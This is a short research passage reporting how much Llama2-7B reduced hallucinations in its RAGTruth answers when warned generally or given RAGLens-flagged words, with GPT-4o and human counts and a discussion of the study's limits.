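Xiong and colleagues tested whether a model can correct its own answers after a warning. They gave Llama2-7B 450 of its answers from RAGTruth and asked it to revise them. One prompt said only that the answer contained hallucinations, and the other also listed the words that RAGLens had flagged. According to GPT-4o, the number of hallucinated answers fell from 170 to 164 with the general warning and to 154 with the flagged words. Two people who reviewed 45 of the answers counted 32 hallucinated answers before revision, 28 after the general warning, and 25 after the warning with flagged words.

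Telling the model which words were wrong helped a little, but most of the errors remained. The prompts didn't show which passage the model had misread, or whether it had misread one, so a prompt that included the traced passage might do better. The results also don't show whether successful revisions corrected the errors or just deleted them. Deleting the soft-ball temperature and correcting it to 235–240 °F would both count as a success, but only the correction would answer the user's question.
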